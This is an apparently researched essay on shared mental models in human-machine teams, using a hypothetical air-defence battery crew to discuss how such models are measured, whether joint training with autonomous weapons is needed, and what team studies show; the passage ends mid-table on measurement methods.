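# Shared mental models in human-machine teams: what joint training costs and whether militaries provide it

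## Mental models, teams and autonomous weapons

A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified understanding of how something works, used to explain it and predict what it will do. People have mental models of cars, diseases and their colleagues. Psychologists say a team has a shared mental model when its members understand their task and each other similarly enough to expect the same things to happen. Most of the research concerns all-human teams, such as aircrews and infantry sections. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to human-machine teams, in which at least one person and one machine with some autonomy do interdependent work towards a common goal.

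Prediction is unusually important with an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (the person who activates it, supervises it or can stop it). An operator who predicts wrongly may leave the weapon running when it is about to fire at a friendly aircraft, or switch it off just as a real missile comes in. The practical question is how much practice people need, with each other and with the weapon, to predict both well enough to step in at the right moment, and whether armed forces give them that much.

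### One operator and one weapon

In a hypothetical case, a sergeant supervises an interceptor battery that guards an air base. In automatic mode, the radar tracks everything in the air nearby, the software sorts each object by speed, height and heading, and the launcher fires at whatever the software classifies as an incoming missile, unless the sergeant presses a stop button first. She has never read the code and relies on a much simpler mental model: the battery will fire at anything fast, low and inbound; about ten seconds pass between the warning tone and the launch; and the stop button works only until the launch. With these rules she can explain why the battery ignored a slow drone this morning and predict what it will do about an object that has just appeared on her screen.

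Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, quote a 1986 definition of a mental model as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, people simplify a complex system as far as they can while giving up as little performance as possible. The resulting models are often practical but wrong. The psychologist Donald Norman gave the example of a user who presses "clear" on a calculator many more times than the machine requires.

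Extra key presses on a calculator do no harm. But suppose the battery's software also classes a steeply descending aircraft as a missile, and the sergeant does not know this. Her rule could work for months, because steep descents near the base are rare, and every uneventful shift would seem to confirm it. Mental models change slowly. Some researchers think they develop gradually, while others think they change in spurts, when a person finds a better model to replace the old one. The same review reports that inaccurate models can be hard to correct, so it matters what an operator learns first.

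### The 1993 proposal

If the sergeant works with a lieutenant who talks to the air traffic controllers and can also order a stop, she has to predict what he will do as well as what the battery will do. She has to predict whether he will call out if an airliner strays off course or will expect her to spot it, because ten seconds leave little time to ask.

Cannon-Bowers and Salas extended the idea of a mental model to teams in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinated smoothly without open communication (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*). Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) set out the idea more fully in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. They argued that members with shared knowledge can "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task", and can therefore coordinate their actions and adapt to the demands of the task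 and their teammates.

They proposed that each member holds up to four models. The equipment model covers the technology, such as what the battery's radar detects and what the button does. The task model covers procedures, strategies, likely complications and surrounding conditions, such as what to do when an unidentified aircraft enters the zone. The team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and patterns of communication, including who calls a stop and who tells the controllers. The team model covers each teammate's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses. If the lieutenant is new and slow to interrupt, that belongs in the sergeant's team model.

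Later researchers usually combine the four models into two. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of undergraduates in a flight-combat simulation and separated task-based from team-based models. In the terms now common, the taskwork model covers equipment and task, and the teamwork model covers team interaction and the team itself. Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, object that knowing how members should communicate differs from knowing which member has which expertise, and that researchers have mostly assumed the two-part structure without testing it. They keep the four contents apart and add a fifth, a shared understanding of time, which might be useful to a crew with ten seconds to act.

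An autonomous weapon is hard to place in either scheme. It belongs in the taskwork model if it is treated as equipment, and also in the teamwork model if it is treated as a teammate. Treating it as a teammate raises the disputed question of whether a machine can hold a model of its human partners.

Team members can share a mental model without all knowing the same things. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a second officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand the radar in detail, but does need to know when the radar scope lacks crucial flight information, so as to supply it. Stout and her colleagues put less weight on overlap than on compatible knowledge, which lets each member interpret and predict what the other does. They admit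 that nobody can say exactly which knowledge members must share without studying the question. They suspect that in fast-changing conditions the most important part is what they call strategic knowledge, which covers what to do when a plan fails or necessary information is missing.

On their account, teams build and refine shared models mainly when they have time to talk through plans, roles and expectations, and rely on those models when they don't. A crew therefore needs to use training to learn what its members expect of each other, rather than waiting for an emergency.

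### Lasting knowledge and knowledge of the moment

A mental model differs from situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is going on now. The standard definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The sergeant has situation awareness when she notices two objects on the screen, realises that one is an airliner and the other is not, and expects the second to enter the firing zone in half a minute. That knowledge is out of date by the end of her shift, but her mental model of how the battery classifies objects still applies.

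The two depend on each other. A mental model helps a person know where to look, infer what the display does not show and project what will happen next. But a person with a good model can still miss what is happening. Stout and colleagues describe the December 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines flight in the Florida Everglades, in which the crew became preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged. Nothing in that account suggests that the pilots misunderstood how autopilots work.

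The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes team situation awareness, the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, the degree to which members have the same awareness where their jobs overlap. The study adds that if people and machines swap duties during a mission, the crew has to track who is doing what from minute to minute, and can't just learn it once and store it in a mental model. This applies to weapons with more than one mode.

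Some researchers have tested what people knew at one moment and reported the result as their mental model. In one common technique, researchers halt a simulation without warning and quiz participants on what is happening in it. This measures situation awareness, and a good score is at best indirect evidence of a good mental model.

### How researchers draw out a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Norman distinguished the system itself, the engineer's model of the system, the user's mental model, and the researcher's model of the user's mental model. Published studies report only the last of these. Researchers have several methods for constructing it, a process they call elicitation.

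The simplest way to measure a mental model is a questionnaire. In a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews, described by Stout and colleagues, each man took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven of his crewmates. Other questionnaires ask people to rate how much they agree with a statement. Rating scales are quick, but they record only the content of someone's beliefs and not their structure, meaning how the beliefs connect. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies and found that both kinds of measure predicted how well teams performed, but only those that captured structure predicted how team members worked together.

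Concept maps capture the structure of a mental model by having people arrange a given set of concepts, for example by placing a mission's actions in order. In card sorting, people put cards describing incidents into piles that make sense to them. Researchers can also build a map from what team members say or write in their own words, which avoids imposing the researchers' concepts but takes far more labour.

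Researchers often measure mental models with relatedness ratings, as Lim and Klein did in their study of 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces. Ten weeks after the teams had formed, each soldier received 14 statements about equipment, procedures and tasks, for example that team members carry out routine maintenance of their weapons in the field, or that the team is highly effective. He rated how closely the statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were related, from 1 to 7, and then did the same for 14 statements about how team members deal with each other. A program called Pathfinder turned each set of ratings into a network, with the statements as points and close links between those he had rated as closely related. The first network represented his taskwork model and the second his teamwork model.

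This is thorough, but it has gaps. Lim and Klein chose the statements, so a soldier whose understanding depended on something else could not show it. A link between two statements also doesn't show whether the soldier thinks one causes the other. This could matter a good deal for an operator. "The link to headquarters fails" and "the battery holds its fire" may be close together in two people's networks even though one person thinks the first causes the second and the other thinks the first prevents it.

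All these methods can measure only what the researcher thinks to ask about. Asking may also change the answer, since a question about how far an AI system deserves trust can make an operator more sceptical of it. Some studies don't measure mental models at all. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites an experiment that treated a shared display as a shared task model without checking how the participants understood the task. Such a result may show that the display helped, but not that a shared mental model was the reason.

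An easier way to measure shared mental models is to ask team members whether they think they understand things alike. Van Rensburg and colleagues developed a 20-item questionnaire that works across very different teams because it does not depend on any particular task. The researchers acknowledge that it measures perceived agreement, which can give a false indication of sharing. For example, two operators may each feel sure that the other knows who calls the stop, yet have different people in mind.

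### Similarity and accuracy

Once researchers have elicited each member's model, they can compare the models with each other to measure similarity, or with a correct reference to measure accuracy.

Suppose the sergeant and the lieutenant each answer the same ten questions about when the battery will fire and who is allowed to stop it. Each question has one right answer and several wrong ones.

| Number of questions | What they answer | Same answer? | Sergeant right | Lieutenant right |
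|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both give the right answer | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Both give the same wrong answer | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Only the sergeant is right | No | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | They give different wrong answers | No | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | | **8 the same** | **7** | **6** |

The sergeant and the lieutenant agree on eight of the ten questions, so their similarity is 0.8. The sergeant's accuracy is 0.7 and the lieutenant's is 0.6, so their mean accuracy is 0.65.

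The second row is the worrying one. Suppose both believe that the battery holds its fire when the link to headquarters fails, when in fact it carries on in automatic mode, and that only the lieutenant may order a stop, when the rules allow either of them to. A short conversation might reveal their differences on the other two questions, but on these two it would only reassure them. They would coordinate smoothly while acting on the same false beliefs, and their agreement on both questions would raise their similarity score.

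High accuracy does force similarity up. If two people each answer nine questions out of ten correctly, they must both be right on at least eight, because between them they miss at most two. In general, with accuracies *a* and *b*, the share of questions on which both are right is at least *a* + *b* − 1. High similarity does not guarantee accuracy, however, because two people can agree on every question and be wrong each time. Among the Singaporean teams, similarity and accuracy were correlated, at 0.57 for taskwork models and 0.53 for teamwork models, but these correlations are far too weak for one measure to replace the other.

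To measure how similar two soldiers' networks were, Lim and Klein divided the number of links the networks shared by the number of different links across both. If two networks have 15 links each and share 5, they contain 25 different links in all, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. Lim and Klein averaged this score over every pair in a team (a team of eight has 28 pairs). For accuracy, they compared each soldier's network with the averaged network of three army captains. The typical team scored about 0.2 on both measures. These scores are not directly comparable with the imaginary sergeant and lieutenant's 0.8, which came from a quiz, so they don't show that the soldiers were worse matched.

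The captains' networks matched each other at 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork, much better than the soldiers' did but well short of 1. So "accurate" here means close to the average of three experienced people who did not entirely agree. Other researchers distinguish this kind of accuracy from closeness to an ideal model of the system, which may be hard to work out. The distinction matters for a weapon because a veteran operator's idea of when it fires could differ from the behaviour of the software that actually controls firing.

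For weapon crews, measuring how similar members' mental models are is of limited use without also measuring accuracy, because a crew can agree about when the weapon will fire and be wrong. Some researchers define shared mental models by similarity alone, which seems right for pure conventions. For example, people passing in a corridor do fine whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Which of two operators speaks first in an alarm may also be a pure convention.

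Both scores are also poorly suited to teams that divide labour. If the pilot does not need to understand the radar, a test should not mark the pilot down for not understanding it. The psychologist Nancy Cooke has proposed instead testing each member only on his or her own role, testing members on each other's roles, or checking whether at least one person on the team knows each important fact. Researchers have used these methods less often than plain similarity and accuracy. The last would be a poor safeguard for a weapon crew with ten seconds to act if the person who knows the fact is not the one at the controls.

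### Kinds of weapon and what the operator does

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given at the start comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive that also defines related types of weapon system. The types differ mainly in whether a person or the system selects the target.

A remotely piloted weapon, which the directive calls a remotely operated platform, is actively controlled by a person in another location. This definition doesn't specify how much the munitions on board do without the operator. In the simplest case, the operator steers, watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. Because the operator decides most of what the machine does next, they have comparatively little to predict.

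A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may also find and track possible targets, point them out, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in. A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. If the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, and the weapon itself picks out the tanks, it is autonomous.

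Even with semi-autonomous weapons, much can depend on the operator's understanding. With some homing missiles, the operator selects a target and launches, and the seeker switches on later, in flight. The directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous because they rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view. An operator who misjudges where the seeker will be pointing, or what else will have moved there by then, can follow those procedures and still hit something nobody selected.

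The operator of an autonomous weapon makes the main decision earlier, when choosing whether to activate it, where, for how long and in what mode. The weapon then selects and engages targets that the operator may never have seen. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning their design lets a person end an engagement, even after a malfunction, before the damage becomes unacceptable. The sergeant's battery in automatic mode is one of them. When she switches it on, she has to predict what it will do with every kind of object that might turn up during the shift. She has to predict again each time the warning tone sounds, when she has ten seconds to judge whether it is about to make a mistake. If a weapon has no provision for stopping it, the operator can make only the first prediction and has to get it right before the target has appeared.

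## Three views on how to prepare people to work with machines

An operator who has to predict what a weapon will do can get help from her training, the weapon's design or the people around her. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. Some want people and machines to train together, at length and repeatedly. Others would make the weapon predictable enough to use as a tool, so that operators have less to learn. A group of team researchers doubts that teams coordinate because their members' knowledge matches, and would train crews to adapt when things go wrong. Few writers hold only one of these positions. Most also write about AI in general, so applying their arguments to the sergeant's battery sometimes extends them beyond what they claim.

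### Training people and machines together

The case for joint training starts from all-human teams. The National Academies study of human-AI teams argues that practising as a team improves performance, helps members adapt, reduces errors and builds shared understanding. If people who already share a language and much common sense need this practice, a crew that includes a machine presumably needs it too.

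The committee discusses the three methods most common in the research. In procedural training, a team repeats a standard way of doing its task, which suits stressful work where departing from the standard could be disastrous. In cross-training, each member learns the duties of the others. In perturbation training, instructors deliberately disrupt the task so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate. Simulators are useful partly because they let trainees experience events that rarely happen on duty; one could show the sergeant a dozen steep descents in an afternoon.

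The next premise is that machines are harder to understand than people. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a study that found 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. That was mostly older automation, which followed written rules. Modern AI systems generally learn patterns from data instead, so there are no rules to look up, and even the developers often don't know which features of a situation the system relies on. Endsley concludes that users have to build their mental models through experience and often get them wrong. A system that keeps learning can also change without its users noticing, which leaves their mental models outdated.

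People are bad at noticing these gaps in their own understanding. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only weakly related to their actual awareness. The National Academies committee describes a related problem, which is that many people want an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one and assume it has abilities it lacks.

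In *Responsible (use of) AI*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) recommend model cards, clear interfaces, and software that monitors an AI system and overrides it when its output is unsafe. A model card is a short document that sets out what data went into an AI model, how well it performs and where it may be unreliable. The researchers think that understanding these tools helps people form a mental model of the system, but that people still need "rich experience with the AI across contexts". Operators would watch the system handle a series of scenarios, some of them morally contentious, that instructors gradually made harder and more ambiguous. The purpose is to let operators predict what the system will do in new situations, so Lyons and colleagues expect a wider and more challenging range of scenarios to help more.

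Finally, the training has to continue. Endsley wants refresher courses to teach people how an AI system's abilities have changed. The National Academies committee wants instructors to keep reassessing the training for the same reason. It also wants teams to practise with AI that gives both right and wrong answers, so that the teams can keep working when the real system fails.

None of these writers says how many hours this would take. In 2022 the committee found plenty of training resources for all-human teams but none explicitly devoted to human-AI teams. It did not know whether the existing methods would work for human-AI teams, and it thought some might not.

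The committee lists ten research gaps, several of which concern how much one person can absorb. The operator has to learn her own role, how the machine behaves, and how to interact with both it and her human teammates. In some teams the machines must also learn to work with each other, and then everyone has to practise together. Nobody has worked out how to teach all of this without overwhelming the operator.

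The committee judged that AI systems did not understand basic ideas about teamwork and could not fully understand ordinary language, so it recommended that training concentrate on taskwork until the systems improved. The language gap was already closing a year later, when Endsley credited ChatGPT with an excellent command of natural language, though she doubted that it understood context. The committee also could not say how training affects people's trust in a machine, when to drill a standard procedure and when to vary the practice, or whether the machine might coach its own team.

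Its six research objectives follow from these gaps. It calls for researchers to develop training content, test the traditional methods on human-AI teams, teach people what to expect from the machine, and build simulators, perhaps from existing video games. It also calls for them to adapt materials to teams of different sizes and compositions, and to find ways to train people to trust the machine neither too much nor too little.

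### Why some critics call untrained control nominal

Some critics of autonomous weapons take the argument further and conclude that a person who can stop a weapon but lacks enough training controls it in name only.

The reasoning depends on what control requires. Another chapter of the National Academies report, *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, cites Boardman and Butcher, two researchers in a NATO working group, who list five conditions for meaningful control. A person must be free to choose, be able to affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict how the system will behave. A stop button can meet the second condition, and ten seconds might meet the third. But the sergeant can't learn from the button whether the battery is about to make a mistake. If she could learn that only through long practice with the battery, then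 without the practice she can press the button but has no good basis for deciding when.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) hold that the quality of human involvement depends on both training and design. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ICRAC warns that operators with little time to veto an attack will overlook ambiguity, suppress their doubts and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. If time pressure causes these errors, training may reduce them without eliminating them. ICRAC also considers it unacceptable for weapons to select and attack targets on their own, so it probably wouldn't accept the sergeant's battery however well she trained.

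### Designing a weapon that people can use as a tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2021) also argues that people must be able to predict what will happen when they use automation, because they are responsible for it. But he thinks making it predictable is mainly the designer's job. For example, when someone drags a file to the trash can on a computer screen, they can see both the object and the action, and the result doesn't surprise them. Shneiderman supports AI systems that can explain their decisions, but he prefers control panels so clear that users don't need an explanation.

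In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman argues that a machine under this much human control can still do a lot by itself. He traces the opposite view to a well-known 1978 scale, whose ten levels run from human control to full automation, so that every gain in automation means some loss of control for the user. He proposes rating automation and human control separately, and aiming for high levels of both. A modern digital camera, for example, uses a lot of AI, but its owner still gets the picture she wants.

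Ben Shneiderman thinks designers go wrong when they picture the machine as a teammate. In a chapter of his book *Human-Centered AI*, excerpted under the title *Hitting the Books*, he describes a team designing a rescue robot that sent its operator written descriptions of what was in front of it. Video would have given the operator more information faster. The designers had imitated a human colleague instead of using what machines do well. The metaphor can also mislead users about what a machine can do and who is responsible for it. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who wrote that robots "fail as teammates" and that people react badly when a robot described as a teammate doesn't act like one. He adds that in a military chain of command, it has to be clear which person is answerable.

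The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) distinguishes three ways of controlling an autonomous weapon: limiting the weapon itself, limiting the environment where it is used, and letting people interact with it during use. Someone who puts the burden on design would do as much as possible with the first two, before the operator sits down. If engineers discover the battery's mistake about steep descents, they can correct the software, or the base can close the airspace while the battery is in automatic mode. Either would be safer than relying on the sergeant to remember a drill from last spring with ten seconds left. If the designers remove enough of these surprises, she may have only a few rules to learn.

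This works best for weapons with narrow behaviour that engineers can test thoroughly. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that raises human certification of weapons as an alternative to human control, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while autonomous systems interpret messy surroundings and decide under uncertainty. Many real systems fall between the two. The closer a weapon is to the automated end, the better its operator can predict its later behaviour from tests.

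A more ambitious claim is that autonomy lowers the skill an operator needs, because she no longer has to master any task the machine takes over. This claim has some merit, since someone who gives a drone a list of waypoints doesn't need to be able to fly it by hand between them.

Endsley disagrees. She draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that automation often makes the human's job harder and more important. In Bainbridge's view, operators need additional skill to understand the automation, and may also have to take over when it fails, after their old skills have faded from lack of use. Endsley thinks better automation can make this worse, because the more reliable it is, the less likely people are to notice a critical problem and be able to step in. How much these problems matter for a weapon depends on what the operator has to do in an emergency.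 If the sergeant only has to press stop, she doesn't need to know how to aim an interceptor by hand, but she still has to judge when to press.

Shneiderman accepts that the case for autonomy in defensive systems can be strong, but says that no weapon should be fully autonomous. He also does not think good design makes training unnecessary, since he counts a proper training budget as part of a culture of safety.

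### Tool or teammate

This disagreement is about sixty years old. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a literature review, traces Shneiderman's side to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposals for augmenting human abilities, and the other side to J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague. Shneiderman's side is in the minority, according to another review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024). Critics complain that its favourite examples, such as a camera that waits for its owner to press the shutter, are too easy. They say people want machine teammates for complex, mentally demanding work with several things happening at once, such as operating a battery that is tracking forty objects.

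The National Academies committee responds directly to Shneiderman. It concedes that AI systems fall well short of good teammates, but thinks it useful to describe what a good teammate does and build towards that. A rifle or a map is not a team member, because team members depend on each other and each act with some independence. But they don't all have to be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. As machines become more capable, people need to coordinate with them more. The committee wants humans in charge, and denies that calling a machine a teammate gives it equal authority.

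Shneiderman does too. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), his approach even allows teammate metaphors, as long as humans keep the final say. Much of the dispute is therefore about which words to use and how those words influence what designers build. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose thinking of the machine as a sidekick.

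Whether a machine is treated as a tool or a partner affects the training people need, as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society points out in its *TG of the Month*. Someone learning to use a tool needs to know what its controls do and where it stops working. Someone learning to work with a partner also has to practise sharing tasks, passing on information and noticing when the partner is in difficulty.

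*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) compares an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot trusts her life to the autopilot without much thought because its function is rigid and easy to check. She would be far more uneasy about the drone, because she would have to rely on it to protect her in situations that nobody had fully specified. People may not need to treat a machine as a partner if they can predict its actions precisely, but they need some idea of its goals and abilities when they can't see what determines its actions.

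By this test, the sergeant's battery is a tool as long as it follows a few fixed rules and she knows them. If the manufacturer replaces those rules with a classifier trained on thousands of radar tracks, the battery becomes more like the wingman, even though the launcher and the stop button may look the same.

### Training crews to coordinate

Both sides have assumed that the operator coordinates well because she knows the right things. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman and colleagues challenged the usual version of this assumption. They objected that researchers had mostly explained how teams think by looking for similar, fixed knowledge in individual members.

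Their alternative starts with the definition of a team. *Theoretical Underpinning of Interactive Team Cognition* contrasts a typing pool, whose members all do the same job independently, with a surgical team. A nurse, a surgeon and an anaesthetist have different jobs that depend on each other, so, like the fighter pilot and the radar officer, they don't need identical knowledge.

Cooke and colleagues argue that team cognition is something a team does when it plans, assesses a situation or makes a decision, rather than a stock of knowledge it has. They therefore say researchers should study and measure it in the team as a whole, not just add up the members' scores. They also argue that researchers can't separate it from the context in which the team is working.

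Suppose the sergeant and the lieutenant both get full marks on the ten-question quiz. An air traffic controller then tells the lieutenant that an airliner has turned towards the base. Both know that he should tell the sergeant, but he finishes another call first, and she hears about it after nine seconds. A researcher could not detect this problem from their quiz scores, but could by recording who told whom what, and when.

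In perturbation training, a crew practises under conditions that keep changing, so that it gets used to noticing a breakdown and finding a way round it. Instructors might cut the lieutenant's line to the controllers, delay the warning tone or have the battery misclassify an aircraft, all without telling the crew beforehand. The National Academies committee notes that this training has sometimes worked better than cross-training in direct comparisons. It may be especially useful for a crew whose next emergency won't resemble its drills.

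The theory also makes it easier to think of a machine as part of a team. Anyone who explains coordination by shared knowledge has to say what it would mean for the battery to have a mental model of the sergeant. If coordination lies in interaction, it may be enough to ask whether the battery gives her the right information in time and responds properly when she acts.

But practicing coordination can't teach a crew a fact that none of them knows. If the sergeant and the lieutenant are both wrong about what the battery does when the link to headquarters fails, better communication won't reveal the error. A drill that cut the link would correct them only if the simulator behaved like the real battery.

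Lyons, Sycara and colleagues treat communication as the way teams build shared mental models, so interaction need not replace shared knowledge. If they are right, Cooke's drills and the joint training Endsley wants could look much the same to an observer. The researchers would still disagree about why the drills worked, and about whether to test the crew afterwards with a quiz or by watching how it handles a surprise.

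### The questions that divide them

The case for long joint training is much weaker if shared models don't cause better performance. Good teams might develop similar models simply because they have worked together for a long time, or because their members are able people who would have done well anyway. Cooke's theory gives another reason to doubt the causal link, since the interaction between teammates might be what improves performance.

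If shared models do help, the amount of training they take matters. A few hours would fit into almost any course, but several months with the same crew would compete with everything else soldiers have to learn and make Shneiderman's approach look more attractive.

The word "shared" also implies that the machine has something to share. If machines can represent what their human partners know and intend, they might adapt to the operator as she adapts to them. Otherwise she has to do all the adapting, and joint training becomes a demanding way to learn to use a tool.

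People can prepare to work with a machine through joint practice or through familiarisation, which means documents, briefings and demonstrations without joint practice. Lyons and colleagues think people need both. Someone who trusts in narrow design might expect a good briefing to be enough, at least for a weapon with a few fixed rules. Relying on briefings alone could save an army a great deal of money, but it could lose aircraft if they turned out not to be enough.

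A crew can lose what it has learned as skills fade, lieutenants get new postings and engineers update the software. An expensive course may be worth the money if the benefits last for years, but if they last for weeks, the armed forces would have to keep paying for it or design weapons that depend less on training.

The remaining question is whether militaries provide long joint training. Even if such training works, it gives the sergeant no more control over the battery unless her army offers it.

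## Whether shared mental models improve all-human teams

The case for joint training depends on shared mental models making crews perform better. Researchers have mostly tested this by measuring the mental models and performance of many teams and correlating the two. Most of the correlations are positive but modest, and they don't show whether the shared models cause the better performance.

### Pairs in a flight simulator

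In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and colleagues had pairs of undergraduates fly a series of combat missions on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how concepts from the task and from working as a pair were related. According to van Rensburg and colleagues, the scale ran from −4 (more of one thing requires less of the other) to 4 (more of one requires more of the other). A network-analysis program then calculated how closely the two students' ratings matched.

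Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team coordinated and communicated better, and pairs with better teamwork flew better missions. Mathieu and colleagues concluded that teamwork fully mediated the link between similar models and performance, meaning that among pairs that worked together equally well, model similarity would not help predict which performed better.

Lim and Klein note that the direct relationship between similarity and performance was not statistically significant. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's tables include a study of 56 teams, probably this one, in which similarity correlated only 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance.

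Mathieu and colleagues ran a similar laboratory study in 2005, which Lim and Klein also summarise. This time, similarity between team members' taskwork models predicted both teamwork and performance, but similarity between their teamwork models predicted neither. The quality of the models, judged against those of several experts, made no significant difference by itself. Teams did best when their members shared high-quality teamwork models.

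### Seventy-one combat teams

Lim and Klein suspected that laboratory teams have too little time to form expectations of each other, so they studied conscripts in the Singapore Armed Forces. The army assigned the soldiers to teams at random and gave every team the same training programme. The soldiers filled in the relatedness ratings described earlier after ten weeks of spending most of their time together.

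Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a combat circuit in the jungle, where it carried out six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades. After each task an assessor rated the team's efficiency and the quality of its work from 1 to 7, and Lim and Klein combined these ratings into one performance score. The army sent teams with poor ratings back for more training.

| Measure of the team's models | Correlation with performance | Coefficient after adjustment |
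|---|---|---|
| Taskwork similarity | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Taskwork accuracy | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Teamwork similarity | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Teamwork accuracy | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The last column adjusts for the team's battalion. It also adjusts similarity for accuracy, and accuracy for similarity. The battalion matters because the three had different commanders, trainers and assessors, and battalion alone accounted for 29% of the variation in scores. Adding the two taskwork measures raised this to 48%, while adding the two teamwork measures instead raised it to 39%.

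Taskwork accuracy has the highest correlation in the table, but the adjustment removes more than half of it, partly because teams with accurate models also tended to have similar ones. The adjustment reduces the correlation for taskwork similarity less. A team one standard deviation above average on taskwork similarity (0.24 instead of 0.20) could expect to score about a third of a point higher on the seven-point performance scale.

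These results are less certain than they look because Lim and Klein used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. A two-sided test usually requires an estimate to be about twice its standard error. After adjustment, taskwork similarity easily meets that threshold at 2.8 times, but the other three measures fall short at 1.6 to 1.8 times.

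Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the shared model was accurate, but they found no sign of this. That is only weak evidence that agreeing on a false model is harmless. A sample of 71 teams is small for detecting such a pattern, and almost all the teams' models differed from the experts' by about the same amount, so Lim and Klein could hardly compare accurate teams with inaccurate ones.

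Earlier studies of accuracy had disagreed. Lim and Klein report that Marks and colleagues (2000) found better performance in teams with more accurate models, while Webber and colleagues (2000) found no significant relationship. A single study can easily miss a real relationship by chance, which is a good reason to pool studies.

### What the pooled studies show

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams in a second meta-analysis from 2010, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. They corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement, which makes a relationship look weaker than it is. After correction, the similarity of teammates' mental models correlated 0.30 with performance, and the accuracy of those models correlated 0.34. The accuracy figure comes from 15 sets of teams, so the result of Webber and colleagues looks more like an exception than the rule.

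A correlation of 0.30 is modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, the team with the more similar models would perform better in about six out of ten randomly chosen pairs of teams, compared with five by chance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the true correlation between similarity and performance lies between 0.05 and 0.54 in 80% of settings, so similarity may hardly matter in some kinds of team.

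The correlation also depends on how performance is measured. Similarity correlated 0.37 with performance as rated by a supervisor or another observer, but 0.25 with an objective count, such as the number of targets destroyed. Observers may give extra credit to a crew that looks well coordinated, but objective scores may depend more on things outside the team's control. Lim and Klein relied on ratings, so their correlations may be somewhat too high.

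The comparison most relevant to weapon crews is between types of team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the link between similar and accurate models and performance was weakest in action teams, such as combat units and operating-room staff, who have to synchronise physical actions under time pressure. The correlation was 0.25 in these teams, 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions, such as management teams, and 0.52 in project teams, though this last figure comes from only three studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had expected the models to matter most in action teams.

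This fits poorly with the original theory, which Cannon-Bowers and Salas developed to explain how expert teams coordinate without talking. It does not refute the theory, because shared models were more strongly associated with better teamwork in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also couldn't separate the effect of team type from other differences between the studies. If studies of action teams relied more on objective scores, for example, that alone would lower the figure for action teams.

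A later study supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. *Study* (Mathias, 2017), a short item in a trade publication, reports that shared mental models predicted performance over time among 30 interns in a surgical simulation programme. Thirty people can form at most 15 teams at once, whereas the pooled estimate for similarity is based on 1,852 teams.

### How the answer changes with the method

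The corrected correlations in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's smaller meta-analysis, of 23 studies, depend heavily on whether the measurement method captures the structure of people's knowledge.

| How researchers drew out the models | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how related concepts are | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps and card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
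| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 | 0.39 |

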